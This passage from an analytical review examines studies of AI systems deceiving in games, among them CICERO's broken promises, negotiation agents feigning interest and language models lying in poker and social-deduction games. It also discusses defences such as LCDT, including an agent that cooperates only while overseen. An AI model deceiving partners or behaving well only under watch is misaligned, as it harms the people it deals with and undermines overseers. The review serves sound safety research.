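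*Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) reached a similar result in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or let the pot grow. Limited reasoning evolved, provided that players sometimes made reasoning mistakes and could hope for larger gains later. The outcomes were close to people's average behaviour in experiments.

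These studies make an escalation of one or two steps plausible but give little support for an endless one. In some games the escalation may also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where level 3 plays the same move as level 0.

### From simulations to people

A simulation can show that a misleading move follows from certain assumptions about payoffs and beliefs, but not that people reason in the assumed way. The simulated seller did exactly the calculation that the level 1 buyer predicted, but a real shopkeeper might have used a rule of thumb or priced both fruits the same out of habit. Alon and colleagues leave open how closely people would follow their model in the buyer and seller game.

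Experiments give some idea of how many steps of recursive reasoning people carry out. In a game that Dayan describes, everyone picks a number from 1 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If people picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice about 34. Someone who expects others to work that out should pick about 22, and reasoning this way indefinitely leads to 1. But a player who picks 1 will usually lose if everyone else stops after a step or two.

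Camerer, Ho and Chong's cognitive hierarchy model puts the average depth of human reasoning at about 1.6 steps. Their count starts at zero for players who don't reason about others, so an average person would be between levels 0 and 1 in the buyer and seller game. Many people would then be vulnerable to a level 1 planner, and a program that assumed everyone was at level 2 or 3 would be prone to the receiver's mistakes. But the estimate is an average, and people may reason further in situations they know well. For example, most people who have sold a house have probably heard of buyers who pretend not to care.

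Alon and colleagues also cite other human research that concerns deception more directly. Oey and colleagues needed a model in which liars and listeners reason about each other to explain several features of how people design lies. Ding and colleagues found that honest children started to deceive after training in theory of mind. Because the researchers provided the training, this result is better causal evidence than the correlation between theory of mind and lying that two reviews of studies of children found. It still doesn't show how many levels of reasoning the children used.

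None of these experiments put people against a planner with a known theory-of-mind level. The 2024 ultimatum study proposes an experiment that would do so, with participants playing games of at least 12 rounds against computerised senders set to different levels. The researchers expect most people to adjust how deeply they reason to match the sender, but people prone to paranoia to reason too deeply about the simple senders.

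## Games with conversation and language models as players

A player in poker or Go can mislead an opponent only through moves, but many games also let players talk. Sending a message usually carries no penalty, so a listener should believe it only if the sender has some reason to tell the truth. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the sender has no such reason, and a careful listener ignores the message. Talk matters when the players' interests partly overlap, as in a negotiation where both sides want a deal but disagree about the terms. A player can then mislead the other with a false statement or a promise it won't keep.

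### Feigned interest in a negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to them, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each player. The players exchange messages and then separately record the division they think they have agreed on. If the records differ, or if they reach no deal, both get nothing.

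Lewis and colleagues found instances in which an agent feigned interest in an item it didn't value and later "compromised" by conceding it. Suppose there are two books, one hat and three balls. The agent values the hat at 4, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. The other player values each book at 2, the hat at 3 and each ball at 1. If the agent admits that it doesn't want the books, the other player can count on getting them and bargain for the hat as well, which would leave the agent with 6 points. If the agent first asks for the books and then gives them up in return for everything else, it gets 10 points and the other player gets 4.

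The agents started from a network trained to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. Those people were generally honest, so imitation alone was unlikely to produce a deceptive message. The researchers then added two methods to raise the agents' scores. In the first, one copy of the network practised against a second, fixed copy and learned from its own scores. In the second, called rollouts, the agent generated ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five ways the conversation could continue after each one, and sent the message with the highest average score.

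Rollouts are the planning loop described earlier, with messages in place of moves. The simulated partner is a network that predicts words and the final deal, with no built-in representation of the partner's beliefs. The researchers write that deceit requires "hypothesising the other agent's beliefs", but an agent that predicts words accurately enough can find the tactic without doing so. The agent also didn't have to invent the tactic, because all ten candidate messages come from a network trained on human conversations, so the search can only choose messages that people sometimes say.

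The researchers tested four versions against people, who had been told that they were negotiating with other people:

| Agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Practice for points | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Practice and rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both methods was the only one to outscore its human partners, but it reached so few deals that it earned slightly less than the agent that only imitated people. Against the imitating network, it had averaged 8.3 points and reached a deal 94 per cent of the time. Its opponent model therefore predicted that people would accept terms that many of them refused. The scores reflect everything the agents did, so they don't show whether feigned interest helped.

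### How CICERO connected its messages to its plans

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, which makes allies valuable, but the rules don't require players to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented CICERO, a program from Meta. CICERO played 40 games in an online league where the other players didn't know it was a program. Its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

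CICERO chose its moves and messages as follows:

1. It predicted what every other player would do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose the move with the best expected result against those predictions.
3. For each player it talked to, it paired its own planned move with a move for that player. It considered only moves the player was fairly likely to make, and picked the one that was best for CICERO.
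4. A language model wrote a message to fit this pair of moves, which the researchers call an intent.
5. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the intent or strategically poor.

CICERO recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version.

To teach the language model this connection, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with intents. They couldn't simply use the moves players went on to make, because players sometimes lied or changed their plans later. Instead, they trained a separate model on conversations in which an automatic lie detector had found no lie, and used that model's predictions as the labels. The language model therefore learned from human messages roughly as though each player had meant what they wrote.

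In this design, a message is honest if it matches CICERO's plan at the time it is sent. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that sending such messages could reveal an attack to its victim. In a test of 126 situations, before the filters were applied, experts judged 93 per cent of messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version without intents. The planner chose CICERO's moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people filled in the later ones. A promise about the next turn therefore reflected what a person might do, and the planner could later choose something else.

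### Whether CICERO lied or changed its plans

Meta described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab. *AI Deception* disputes both claims with transcripts from CICERO's games. In one game, CICERO, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to help defend it against any invasion. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia's player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

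A defender of CICERO can reply that it changed its plans and never lied about them. This is plausible for the agreements with England and Russia, because CICERO may have planned to keep them when it made them. Park and colleagues answer that a change of plans can't explain the North Sea case, where CICERO had planned the attack before it made the promise. The reply holds there only if CICERO's plan switched from attack to defence and back again. The design allows this, and a record of the plan behind each message would show whether it happened. The promise may also have fallen outside the honesty mechanism, since an offer to help if someone invades doesn't correspond to any particular order for the current turn.

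Even an honest message can make a betrayal more likely in this design. Suppose CICERO plans to support England and says so. CICERO takes the conversation into account when it next predicts England's move, so it may now expect England to leave the North Sea undefended. That makes an attack more profitable, and CICERO may choose to attack when it recomputes its plan. England would then lose territory by believing a message that was true when CICERO sent it. Nothing in the steps above makes CICERO warn a partner that its plan has changed.

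The attack in this example exploits a false belief that CICERO's message created. The message is not a misleading move, because CICERO didn't choose it to create that belief. The difference hardly matters to the player in England's position. People normally expect a promise to hold at least until it is time to keep it, and Meta's claim that CICERO is honest suggests more than that its messages match a plan that could change minutes later.

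Another of CICERO's false statements was unrelated to its plans. After CICERO went offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This reply probably came from imitating human players, since there was no move for it to match. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have increased the player's trust. They report numerous examples of deception, but don't say what share of CICERO's 5,277 messages were deceptive.

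### Rewarding a player for manipulating beliefs

CICERO's makers tried to prevent deception, while *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* tried to encourage it in a game called Rescue the General. Four blue players have to drag a general to the edge of the map, and one red player has to find and shoot him. A green player collects wood and has no stake in who wins. Blue players can't see anyone else's role, while the red player sees the role of everyone in view. Players can't chat, so they can judge each other only by their movements and shots.

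The researchers did eight training runs. In four, all players received only the ordinary rewards. In the other four, the red player also received the bonus described earlier, for actions that would lead other players away from its true role. The bonus made up about a quarter of the red player's reward. To calculate it, each agent learned an explicit model of the others' beliefs, which predicted what they would conclude from its actions. The agents no longer needed this model after training.

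| | Ordinary reward only | Ordinary reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability blue players gave to the true roles | 0.707 (± 0.07) | 0.617 (± 0.08) |
| Red player's average score | −8.71 (± 0.04) | −7.21 (± 0.58) |

A player who only counted how many of each role there were would score 0.659 on the first measure. The researchers conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. The averages are consistent with this, but 0.659 is well within the margin of error around 0.617. The gain in score is clearer but small on a scale from −10 for a loss to 10 for a win, and it appeared only at the end of training.

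Red players who were rewarded only for winning did not learn to deceive. The researchers suggest that deception was either less useful than they had expected or too hard to discover. The small improvement with the bonus favours the second explanation, because it suggests that ordinary training had missed a slightly better strategy. An incentive to deceive therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find a way to do it. The green player had no enemies by design, but to the researchers' surprise it learned to hide its role without any bonus, perhaps because blue players had become hostile to anyone who looked green.

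### Poker players with a notebook

The remaining studies used general-purpose language models, whose training text included a great deal about games, bluffing and lying. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play poker against each other in 20 runs of 100 hands each. There were four conditions, with five runs each, which varied whether each copy could keep a file of notes between hands and whether its instructions included advice on poker strategy.

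The researchers separated ordinary bluffs from bluffs that an agent made because its model of that opponent predicted a fold. The table shows the share of hands with at least one of each:

| | Ordinary bluffs | Bluffs based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and strategy advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Notes only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Strategy advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

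In one example, an agent noted that an opponent named Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn" (the third of the four betting rounds). It later raised with a weak hand in three consecutive rounds until Doyle folded. The agents without notes also bluffed but, like the specialised poker programs, did not tailor their bluffs to an opponent.

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of modelling, but part of the result may come from how they measured it. They had a language model grade the agents' models of each other by reading the agents' notes, so an agent forbidden to write notes would score zero even if it had formed some view of its opponents during play. The same problem probably affects the count of bluffs based on a model of the opponent, because without notes there is little evidence of why an agent bluffed. The agents without strategy advice were still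 told to "track opponents", so the modelling was not entirely spontaneous.

The notes don't clearly show belief models either. "Folds to aggression" predicts an action, which a frequency table could also do. A note such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through" describes what the opponent believes, and would count as level 1 in the numbering used earlier. The paper reports that agents often wrote notes of this kind, but it also reports that the highest grade in every run with notes and advice was 3 out of 5, which covers only predictions of actions.

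The notes were not very accurate either. Of 56 labels that agents gave their opponents, 55 per cent were in the right direction, which is not reliably better than guessing. Agents did tend to give stronger descriptions of more unusual opponents. Since all the players were copies of the same model, there may have been few real differences to find, and the experiment doesn't show how such agents would do against people.

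### Lying about a choice

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, looked only at whether a model's message matched its choice, without using notes. In the basic version of the game, the model secretly chooses A or B and sends a message in its own words to the other player, who then chooses. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The instructions don't mention deception. A message counted as deceptive if it named the option the model had not chosen.

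The researchers also changed the game in four ways. In one version, both players could do best by coordinating on A, while B was the safe choice. In another, every outcome was worth zero. In a third, the other player had already chosen before the model sent its message. The last version added the reminder "lying is morally wrong". They ran each version 144 times with each of eight models, and counted these deceptive messages:

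| Model | Opposed interests | Coordination | Nothing at stake | Message too late | Honesty reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 7 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 31 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 41 | 34 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
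| Llama 3 70b | 71 | 61 | 32 | 25 | 58 |

The version with the late message approximates Ward and colleagues' test of intention, which is whether an agent would have acted differently if the effect it wanted were already settled. Five of the eight models lied significantly less when the message could no longer change the other player's choice. This is fairly good evidence that many of their lies depended on the effect those lies could have. The comparison requires no assumptions about what the models were thinking, but it can't show whether they represented the other player's beliefs.

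The lie counts don't match those expected from a model playing only to win. Such a model would lie every time if its opponent would believe it. Against an opponent who suspects this, the best it can do is make its messages uninformative, for example by naming the wrong option half the time. Llama 3 came close to that rate, with 71 lies in 144 games, but it also lied 25 times when the message was too late to matter.

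The models also lied often in the coordination game. In 164 of the 172 lies, a model that had chosen B claimed to have chosen A. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were playing safe while encouraging the other player to take the risk. This may not have helped the models, because in the simplest version of the game the safe option gives the same payoff whatever the other player does. Taylor and Bergen also compared the models' scores on a mathematics test with how much more the models lied when lying could help. Only one of the three correlations was significant, so the study weakly supports the idea that better reasoning makes a model lie more selectively. The study had no human opponents.

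### Secret roles

In social deduction games, some players have a secret role and can win only if the others don't find out. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reduces one of these games, Secret Hitler, to a single question. The model receives an invented record of earlier rounds and the role of secret leader of the Fascist team, then has to answer the other players' demand that it reveal its side. Telling the truth will probably lose it the game. A law in the game forbids lying, but nobody enforces it and the incoming president can pardon any offence.

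All 38 models that the researchers tested lied at least once in two to 30 trials each. This doesn't show that they lie often, because a model that lies in only 5 per cent of trials has a 79 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30. The researchers also designed the scenario to make lying the best strategy, so the result mostly shows that the models can recognise such a situation and sometimes lie in it. Six of the models also lied in a version with teams of snails and slugs, which makes it less likely that the political theme caused the lying.

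DeLeeuw and colleagues also looked for deception inside the models, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into many features that another model then labels. Features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive while the model was lying. In one model, turning such features up or down did not stop the lies. The experiment didn't find a representation of the other players' beliefs, but the labels may be wrong, so this is not evidence that the model lacked one.

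In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) let the models choose their role. Five players go on missions, and before each one every player secretly decides whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors try to sabotage the mission without being accused. The researchers set the points so that defecting would earn more on average, to make up for its greater risk. They ran over 1,000 games with 12 models and ten themes, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company.

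Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 95 per cent of its choices and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 20 per cent, with the other models in between. When Claude 3.7 did defect, it was the most successful of the models. Models that were better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. When the researchers removed some models' trained tendency to refuse requests, the Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often. The altered models were worse at achieving their goals, however, so being more willing to deceive did not make them better at it.

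Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to "outright lie", but their breakdown of the deception gives little support for this. They had GPT-4o sort the successful deceptive statements into falsehoods, omissions, attempts to influence the discussion, and attempts to shift blame. Ten of the 12 models had no falsehoods, and the highest share for any model was 9 per cent. Most models deceived mainly by influencing the discussion, and the two Gemma models did so only by blaming others. As in the negotiation and Diplomacy games, a player can mislead others while saying little that is literally false.

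### A game that requires betrayal

So Long Sucker is a four-player game from 1950 that John Nash helped to design. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win, so the winner has to betray somebody. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), a self-published report, describes 146 games between four language models. Each model could write thoughts that the others didn't see.

Gemini 3 Flash won 9 per cent of the shortest games and 70 per cent of the longest. It often offered to keep an ally's chips safe in an "alliance bank", promised to return them later, and then declared the bank closed. Given that promise, the report's claim that Gemini never technically lied is hard to accept. In games against three copies of itself, it never mentioned a bank, and the four copies took turns. The report takes this as evidence that Gemini exploits weaker players and cooperates with equals,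 but the copies may have fallen into the same routine simply because they are the same model.

The report found 107 cases where a model's private thoughts contradicted what it told the others. In one, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow, then publicly proposed that they work together. This is the most direct textual evidence of planned deception in any of these studies, although a written thought does not prove what produced the message. A lack of such thoughts is even weaker evidence of honesty, since GPT-OSS 120B wrote none in these 146 games but still made promises and broke them.

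The game then opened to the public, and 605 people finished a game against three models. The people won 88.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash won only 3.7 per cent of its games. These win rates can't establish the report's conclusion that AI deception works on other AI systems but not yet on people. The three models shared the wins in the 11.6 per cent of games that people lost, an average of about 3.9 per cent each, so Gemini did about as well as the average model. Its fall from 70 per cent mainly shows that people were much better at the game.

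The report offers a simpler reason for the human players' success, which is that the models fought each other. When a model captured chips and could eliminate a player's piece, it chose another model's 86 per cent of the time, compared with the two-thirds expected if it had picked among its three opponents at random. A person could wait and then defeat the survivors. Nobody recorded what people believed about the models' promises, so a person may have been fooled several times and still won.

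The measure of deceptive talk is also crude. The report counts 1,245 "gaslighting phrases" in the games with people, and 1,000 of these are "as promised". According to the report, models used this phrase around the time they broke a promise, but a player who keeps a promise could use it too.

The players may not represent people in general either, since only about one in ten of those who opened the game finished it. The abandoned games probably didn't inflate the win rate much, because nobody had yet been eliminated in 98 per cent of them.

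### Whether bluffing in a game says anything about conduct outside it

An objection to nearly all these studies is that the players were allowed to deceive. A person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work, and the same may be true of a language model. The studies differ in how far they invited deception, in what they show about belief models, and in who the opponent was:

| Study | What invited deception | Evidence of a belief model | Opponent |
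|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Only the points | None; the network predicts words | Other networks, then people |
| Bakhtin and colleagues | The rules allow broken promises, but the design discouraged false messages | The program predicts moves | People |
| *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* | Hidden roles, plus a bonus in one group | Built in for training | Other trained agents |
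| Lin and Hou | The rules of poker | Inferred from notes | Copies of the same model |
| Taylor and Bergen | Only the payoffs | None; only the effect of changing the game | A simulated player |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | The assigned role and a scripted demand | None found | Scripted players |
| Olson and colleagues | A role that earned more points | Not tested directly | Other language models |
| *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* | Rules that require betrayal | Inferred from private thoughts | Other language models, then people |

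Olson and colleagues raise the objection themselves. They cite the idea of a "magic circle", a space in which the rules of a game replace ordinary social obligations, and they worry that models copy the behaviour of game players from their training data. Their realistic themes were meant to reduce this problem. If the 12 models count equally, they chose to defect about 40 per cent of the time in the fantasy theme. In the eight themes where defecting would harm people such as patients or policyholders, the average was about 25 per cent. (This leaves out a theme about a criminal gang, where the moral roles are reversed.)

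The difference suggests that the models behave somewhat worse when a situation looks like a game. But they also defected in the other themes, and the rate was higher in the financial crisis theme, at about 46 per cent, than in the fantasy theme. Even the hospital theme had roles, rounds and points, so a model could easily tell that no patient was at risk.

The effect of the honesty reminder also indicates how much permission matters. The reminder cut GPT-4 Turbo's lies from 23 to zero, so that model's behaviour in the game is weak evidence of what it would do where honesty was clearly expected. Llama 3 still lied 58 times, compared with 71 without the reminder, so the lack of a stated rule against lying explains much less of its behaviour.

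The objection is weaker for the negotiation agents. They first learned to bargain by imitating people, but later practice and the rollouts favoured messages that earned more points, whether or not bluffing was acceptable. An agent using rollouts would make the same calculation in a real sale with the same payoffs, so permission to bluff explains little of its behaviour. A general-purpose language model has learned from human writing when people consider deception acceptable, so telling it that it is playing a game may change what it does.

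The people who might be misled also have to give permission. Diplomacy players accept that their rivals may break promises, but those who played against CICERO didn't know that one rival was a program. The people who bargained with the negotiation agents were told that they were dealing with other people, and nobody told them that their partners might pretend to want something. An experiment could test the objection directly by giving a model the same payoffs in a game that allows bluffing and in a job where people expect honesty, and by asking its human partners what they believed before they replied.

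## Ways to stop a planner from misleading people

A planner gains from a misleading move because the move changes what the other player believes, the belief changes their reply, and the reply changes the planner's payoff. A designer can make the planner ignore part of this sequence when it chooses a move, or the other player can learn to notice misleading moves.

### A planner that assumes nobody reacts

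Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the action with the best consequences according to its causal model. The forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a variant called "Lonely CDT". Before choosing, the agent removes from its model the last link in every path from its action to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions. It then chooses as though nothing it does now can affect what anyone decides later.

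The agent still needs to predict those decisions, so it uses a fixed estimate of how likely it is to take each of its own actions. Suppose a weak signaller in the war game estimates that it defends half the time and knows that the target attacks after a retreat but not after a defence. It then puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent, whichever action it is considering.

If that fixed chance is q, a weak signaller's two options are worth:

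- Defending: 2 × (1 − q) = 2 − 2q
- Retreating: 3 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 3 − 2q

The weak signaller retreats, because retreating is better by 1 whatever q is. The target then attacks, and the signaller earns 1 instead of the 2 it would have earned by defending. By the same calculation, a strong signaller does better by defending, so both types act honestly.

When nine signallers in ten are strong, this honesty lowers a signaller's average payoff only from 2.9 to 2.8. When four in ten are strong, it raises the average from 1.4 to 1.8 if the target knows how the signaller chooses. In effect, LCDT commits the signaller to honesty, a commitment it otherwise lacks.

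The post is mainly about a human overseer, not an opponent in a game. The worry is that an AI system might behave well during training, while people are checking it, and badly afterwards. In the post's test problem, an agent goes through training stages with an overseer and then deployment stages without one, but it can't tell which stage it is in. If it cooperates, it moves to the next stage, and if it defects, it stops and earns 1 in training or 4 in deployment. It earns nothing if it cooperates to the end.

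With one stage of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d earns d + 4d(1 − d) on average, which is highest when d is five-eighths. (The post gives one-third, which is the solution to an older puzzle with slightly different payoffs.) An ordinary planner therefore sometimes cooperates in training to reach the larger reward later. An LCDT agent assumes it can't influence the overseer, so it sees no benefit in cooperating and always defects. The post treats this as an advantage because the overseer sees the bad behaviour while there is still time to correct it.

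### Objections to LCDT

An LCDT agent also loses many harmless ways of influencing people. By the post's own account, the agent could not even ask a person to open a door, because it would assume that asking makes no difference. For the same reason, it would treat every message in a negotiation as equally useless.

The proposed answer is to use LCDT agents mainly for imitation. In the simplest example, a person chooses one of two actions with probability three-quarters, and the agent scores a point for making the same choice. The agent has to predict the person but not influence them, so LCDT has no causal links to cut and the agent picks the more likely action. The hope is that an agent could imitate a much more capable adviser in the same way, such as an idealised person who can consult copies of themselves.

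Commenters on the post pointed out that one agent's action often changes what another agent can do. In poker, a person can fold only after a bet. Suppose the program estimates that it bets half the time and that the person folds to 60 per cent of bets. Under LCDT, it predicts a 50 per cent chance that the person has no bet to answer, a 30 per cent chance of a fold and a 20 per cent chance of a call. It has to use those same numbers when it works out the value of betting, even though the person would then certainly have a bet to answer.

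One author accepted that the agent's model of the world can be inconsistent in this way, but replied that the inconsistency arises only when the agent makes a decision, and that it can learn from an accurate model the rest of the time. This may be good enough for an imitator, but a poker program has to put a value on the bet. Tic-tac-toe has the same problem, because blocking a line changes which squares the opponent can choose.

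A designer could avoid the contradiction by treating the person's decision as a plan made before the bet, such as "fold six times in ten if there is a bet". The bet doesn't cause the plan, so LCDT has no causal link to cut. But the program then expects bluffing to be profitable, as in the opening example. In the war game, a target with a fixed plan to attack only after a retreat would likewise give a weak signaller a reason to defend. Whether LCDT prevents the misleading move therefore depends on how the designer represents the other player's decision.

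LCDT also weakens planning over several steps. A pool shark that followed it would not lose three cheap games on purpose, because it would assume that losing has no effect on the next bet. But it would have trouble with honest plans that depend on its own later decisions. How much trouble depends on its fixed estimate of what it will do later. If the agent expects to do nothing after the current step, it has no reason to gather information for later. If it expects to continue a project, it may start a long one, provided that the result doesn't depend on another agent's decision. In the post's example, an agent starts a paperclip factory because it expects to keep working on it. The authors acknowledge that the estimate matters in such cases, and one said he did not know where it should come from.

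A milder version of LCDT lets the agent's influence pass through one other decision before the cut. Even this brought back deception in the test problems, so a compromise between LCDT and ordinary planning may be hard to find.

Another objection, from a commenter, is that an agent can harm someone without influencing any decision. Suppose a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps the wires behind them. The person's choice stays the same, but it now has the wrong result. LCDT does not cut the link from the agent to the wires. One of LCDT's authors replied that an overseer could catch this in training, because the agent assumes it can't influence anyone who is watching and so would have no reason to hide what it had done. The commenter answered that training would then remove only the tricks people notice.

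An LCDT agent can also exploit a false belief that someone already has. If a goalkeeper expects a shot to the left because of earlier matches, the agent can shoot to the right. They move at the same time, so there is again no link from the agent's decision to the goalkeeper's for LCDT to cut. A commenter thought this might count as deception, but one of LCDT's authors disagreed because the shot openly shows what the agent wants. The agent does not choose the shot to cause or prolong the goalkeeper's mistake, so the shot is not misleading in the sense used here.

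The broader reply in "LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" is that LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent which behaves well in training isn't doing so as a trick, rather than to make the agent behave well. That is useful to an overseer who can inspect and retrain the agent, but less useful to a person who only plays against it.

### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

An agent using LCDT ignores its influence on all other decisions, whereas a path-specific objective excludes only the effects the designer selects. The designer draws a diagram of how the agent's action affects its reward and marks the paths that should not count. The agent is then rewarded as though its action had no effect along those paths.

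In the poker example, where the pot and the bet are each 100 chips, the bet suggests a strong hand and makes the opponent pay 100 chips to stay in. A path-specific objective could remove the first effect and keep the second. The opponent at first thinks a strong hand and a weak one are equally likely. If the bet didn't change that belief, the opponent would expect calling to win 200 chips half the time and lose 100 the other half, so it would call. Bluffing would then lose 100 chips, so the program would check its weak hands. It would still bet its strong hands, which would win 200 chips instead of 100.

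The program would never bluff, but an opponent who knew this would fold to every bet. The program would then average 50 chips a hand, a third less than the 75 it earns by bluffing at equilibrium.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, which Ward co-wrote, tested a path-specific objective in the war game and the number-guessing game. It also tested shielding, which checks whether the agent's policy is deceptive and, if so, replaces it with a safe one. Both methods stopped the signaller from learning to deceive, and the signaller tended to get a higher reward with shielding.

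A likely reason for the difference is that a path-specific objective removes the incentive to deceive without adding an incentive to inform. If the reward in the number-guessing game ignores the report's effect on the target's guess, every report gets the same reward and the signaller has no reason to tell the truth. A shield can fall back on a truthful policy, which helps both players nine times in ten. Because the games are so small, the experiment is weak evidence of how well either method would work in a large system.

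The intelligence report example described earlier has the same difficulty. Ward and colleagues count it as deception when an AI system blocks a report so that a human won't launch a missile. If the system's reward ignored its influence on the launch, the system would have no reason to block the report, but it would also have no reason to pass it on unless the designer supplied one.

Their shutdown example shows why the method may suit an overseer better than a poker player. If an unaligned system's reward ignored its influence on the shutdown decision, the system would refuse to help, because refusing earns 1 and helping loses 1. The human could then tell it apart from an aligned system and would shut it down. This would raise the human's average payoff from 0 to 1 and lower the unaligned system's payoff from 9 to −9. A designer would presumably welcome the unaligned system's loss, but someone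 who builds a poker program wants it to keep its winnings.

### What the designer has to specify

To use LCDT, a designer needs a causal model in which every agent is labeled. According to the post, all of LCDT's guarantees disappear if the labels are wrong. If the model describes a person as a collection of small mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT cuts no causal links and the system can plan to deceive that person. Large language models may already represent agents as a distinct kind of thing, according to the post, because so much of their training text is about agents. Another suggestion in the post is to teach a system to imitate how people attribute intentions to things. People tend to see too many agents, so the system would probably label too many things as agents, which is safer than labeling too few.

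To use a path-specific objective, the designer has to separate the effect on the target's beliefs from other effects and decide which belief to hold fixed. Suppose the poker opponent already thinks, before any bet, that the program has a strong hand 80 per cent of the time. If the objective holds that belief fixed, the program predicts that the opponent will expect to lose 40 chips on average by calling and will fold, so it bluffs. The program can still profit from a false belief the opponent already has, although the objective does not reward it for creating one.

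The method also depends on what kind of opponent model the program has. A belief model predicts what the person thinks, and the designer can hold that prediction fixed. A frequency table gives only the chance that the person folds after each kind of bet, so the designer can't remove the effect of the person's belief without also removing the effect of what it costs to call. A program that learned to bluff from its winnings may have neither kind of model. An explicit belief model therefore makes it easier for a designer to stop a planner from misleading people, although it also helps the planner find new misleading moves.

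In Go and chess, even an accurate belief model might not be enough to stop a program from misleading its opponent. A move affects the opponent's judgement of the position by changing the position, and a program that ignored this effect entirely could hardly play. The designer would have to hold fixed only the mistaken part of the opponent's judgement. One way is to plan against an opponent who judges positions as well as the program does, which is roughly what KataGo already does. CICERO's designers applied their honesty measures only to messages, which avoids this problem but leaves the program free to change its plans.

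### An alarm for the target

People can't always choose how an opponent plans, but they may notice that their predictions keep failing. Alon and colleagues use this idea in the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is read "aleph"), which adds an alarm and a fallback policy to the interactive planning method described earlier.

In the ultimatum game, Bayes' rule doesn't expose a level 1 sender who pretends to be random and then makes only low offers. But most random sequences of offers are much more varied.

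For each type of sender the receiver knows about, the alarm therefore runs two tests after every round:

1. It simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each one with gzip, a common program for making files smaller. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The type fails if the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than most of the simulated ones.
2. It simulates how much the receiver would have earned against that type. The type fails if the receiver's real earnings are unusually high or low.

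A type that fails either test stays ruled out for the rest of the game. Once every type has failed, the receiver concludes that it is facing someone outside its model and refuses all further offers, so both players earn nothing from then on. This gives the sender a reason not to set off the alarm. Alon and colleagues assume that the sender knows how the alarm works and can predict when it will go off.

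### Results in the ultimatum game

The sender still pretended to be random, but had to do so more convincingly. It varied its offers and made some higher ones. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The receiver didn't necessarily earn more, however, because the refusals reduce both players' earnings.

Alon and colleagues compared the receiver's earnings with the 0.1 per round that they expect a deceived receiver to get. They used two kinds of sender, the first of which gains from a deal whenever it keeps more than 0.1 of the unit. Against this sender, the best alarm settings doubled the receiver's earnings to about 0.2, but some others cut them by more than half. Against the second sender, which gains only when it keeps more than 0.5, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only with the least sensitive settings, because with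 the others the alarm soon ended the bargaining.

The alarm also went off against senders who really were random. A receiver without an alarm can expect to earn 0.5 a round from such a sender by accepting everything. Even an insensitive alarm reduced this to about 0.4. The chance of a false alarm was below one-half at the least sensitive settings and close to one at the most sensitive.

False alarms are common partly because the receiver repeats the tests. At the least sensitive setting, each test accepts roughly the middle 80 per cent of simulated results, so a random sender fails a given test about one time in five. The receiver runs both tests after every round and never reinstates a type that has failed, so the chance of a false alarm keeps growing.

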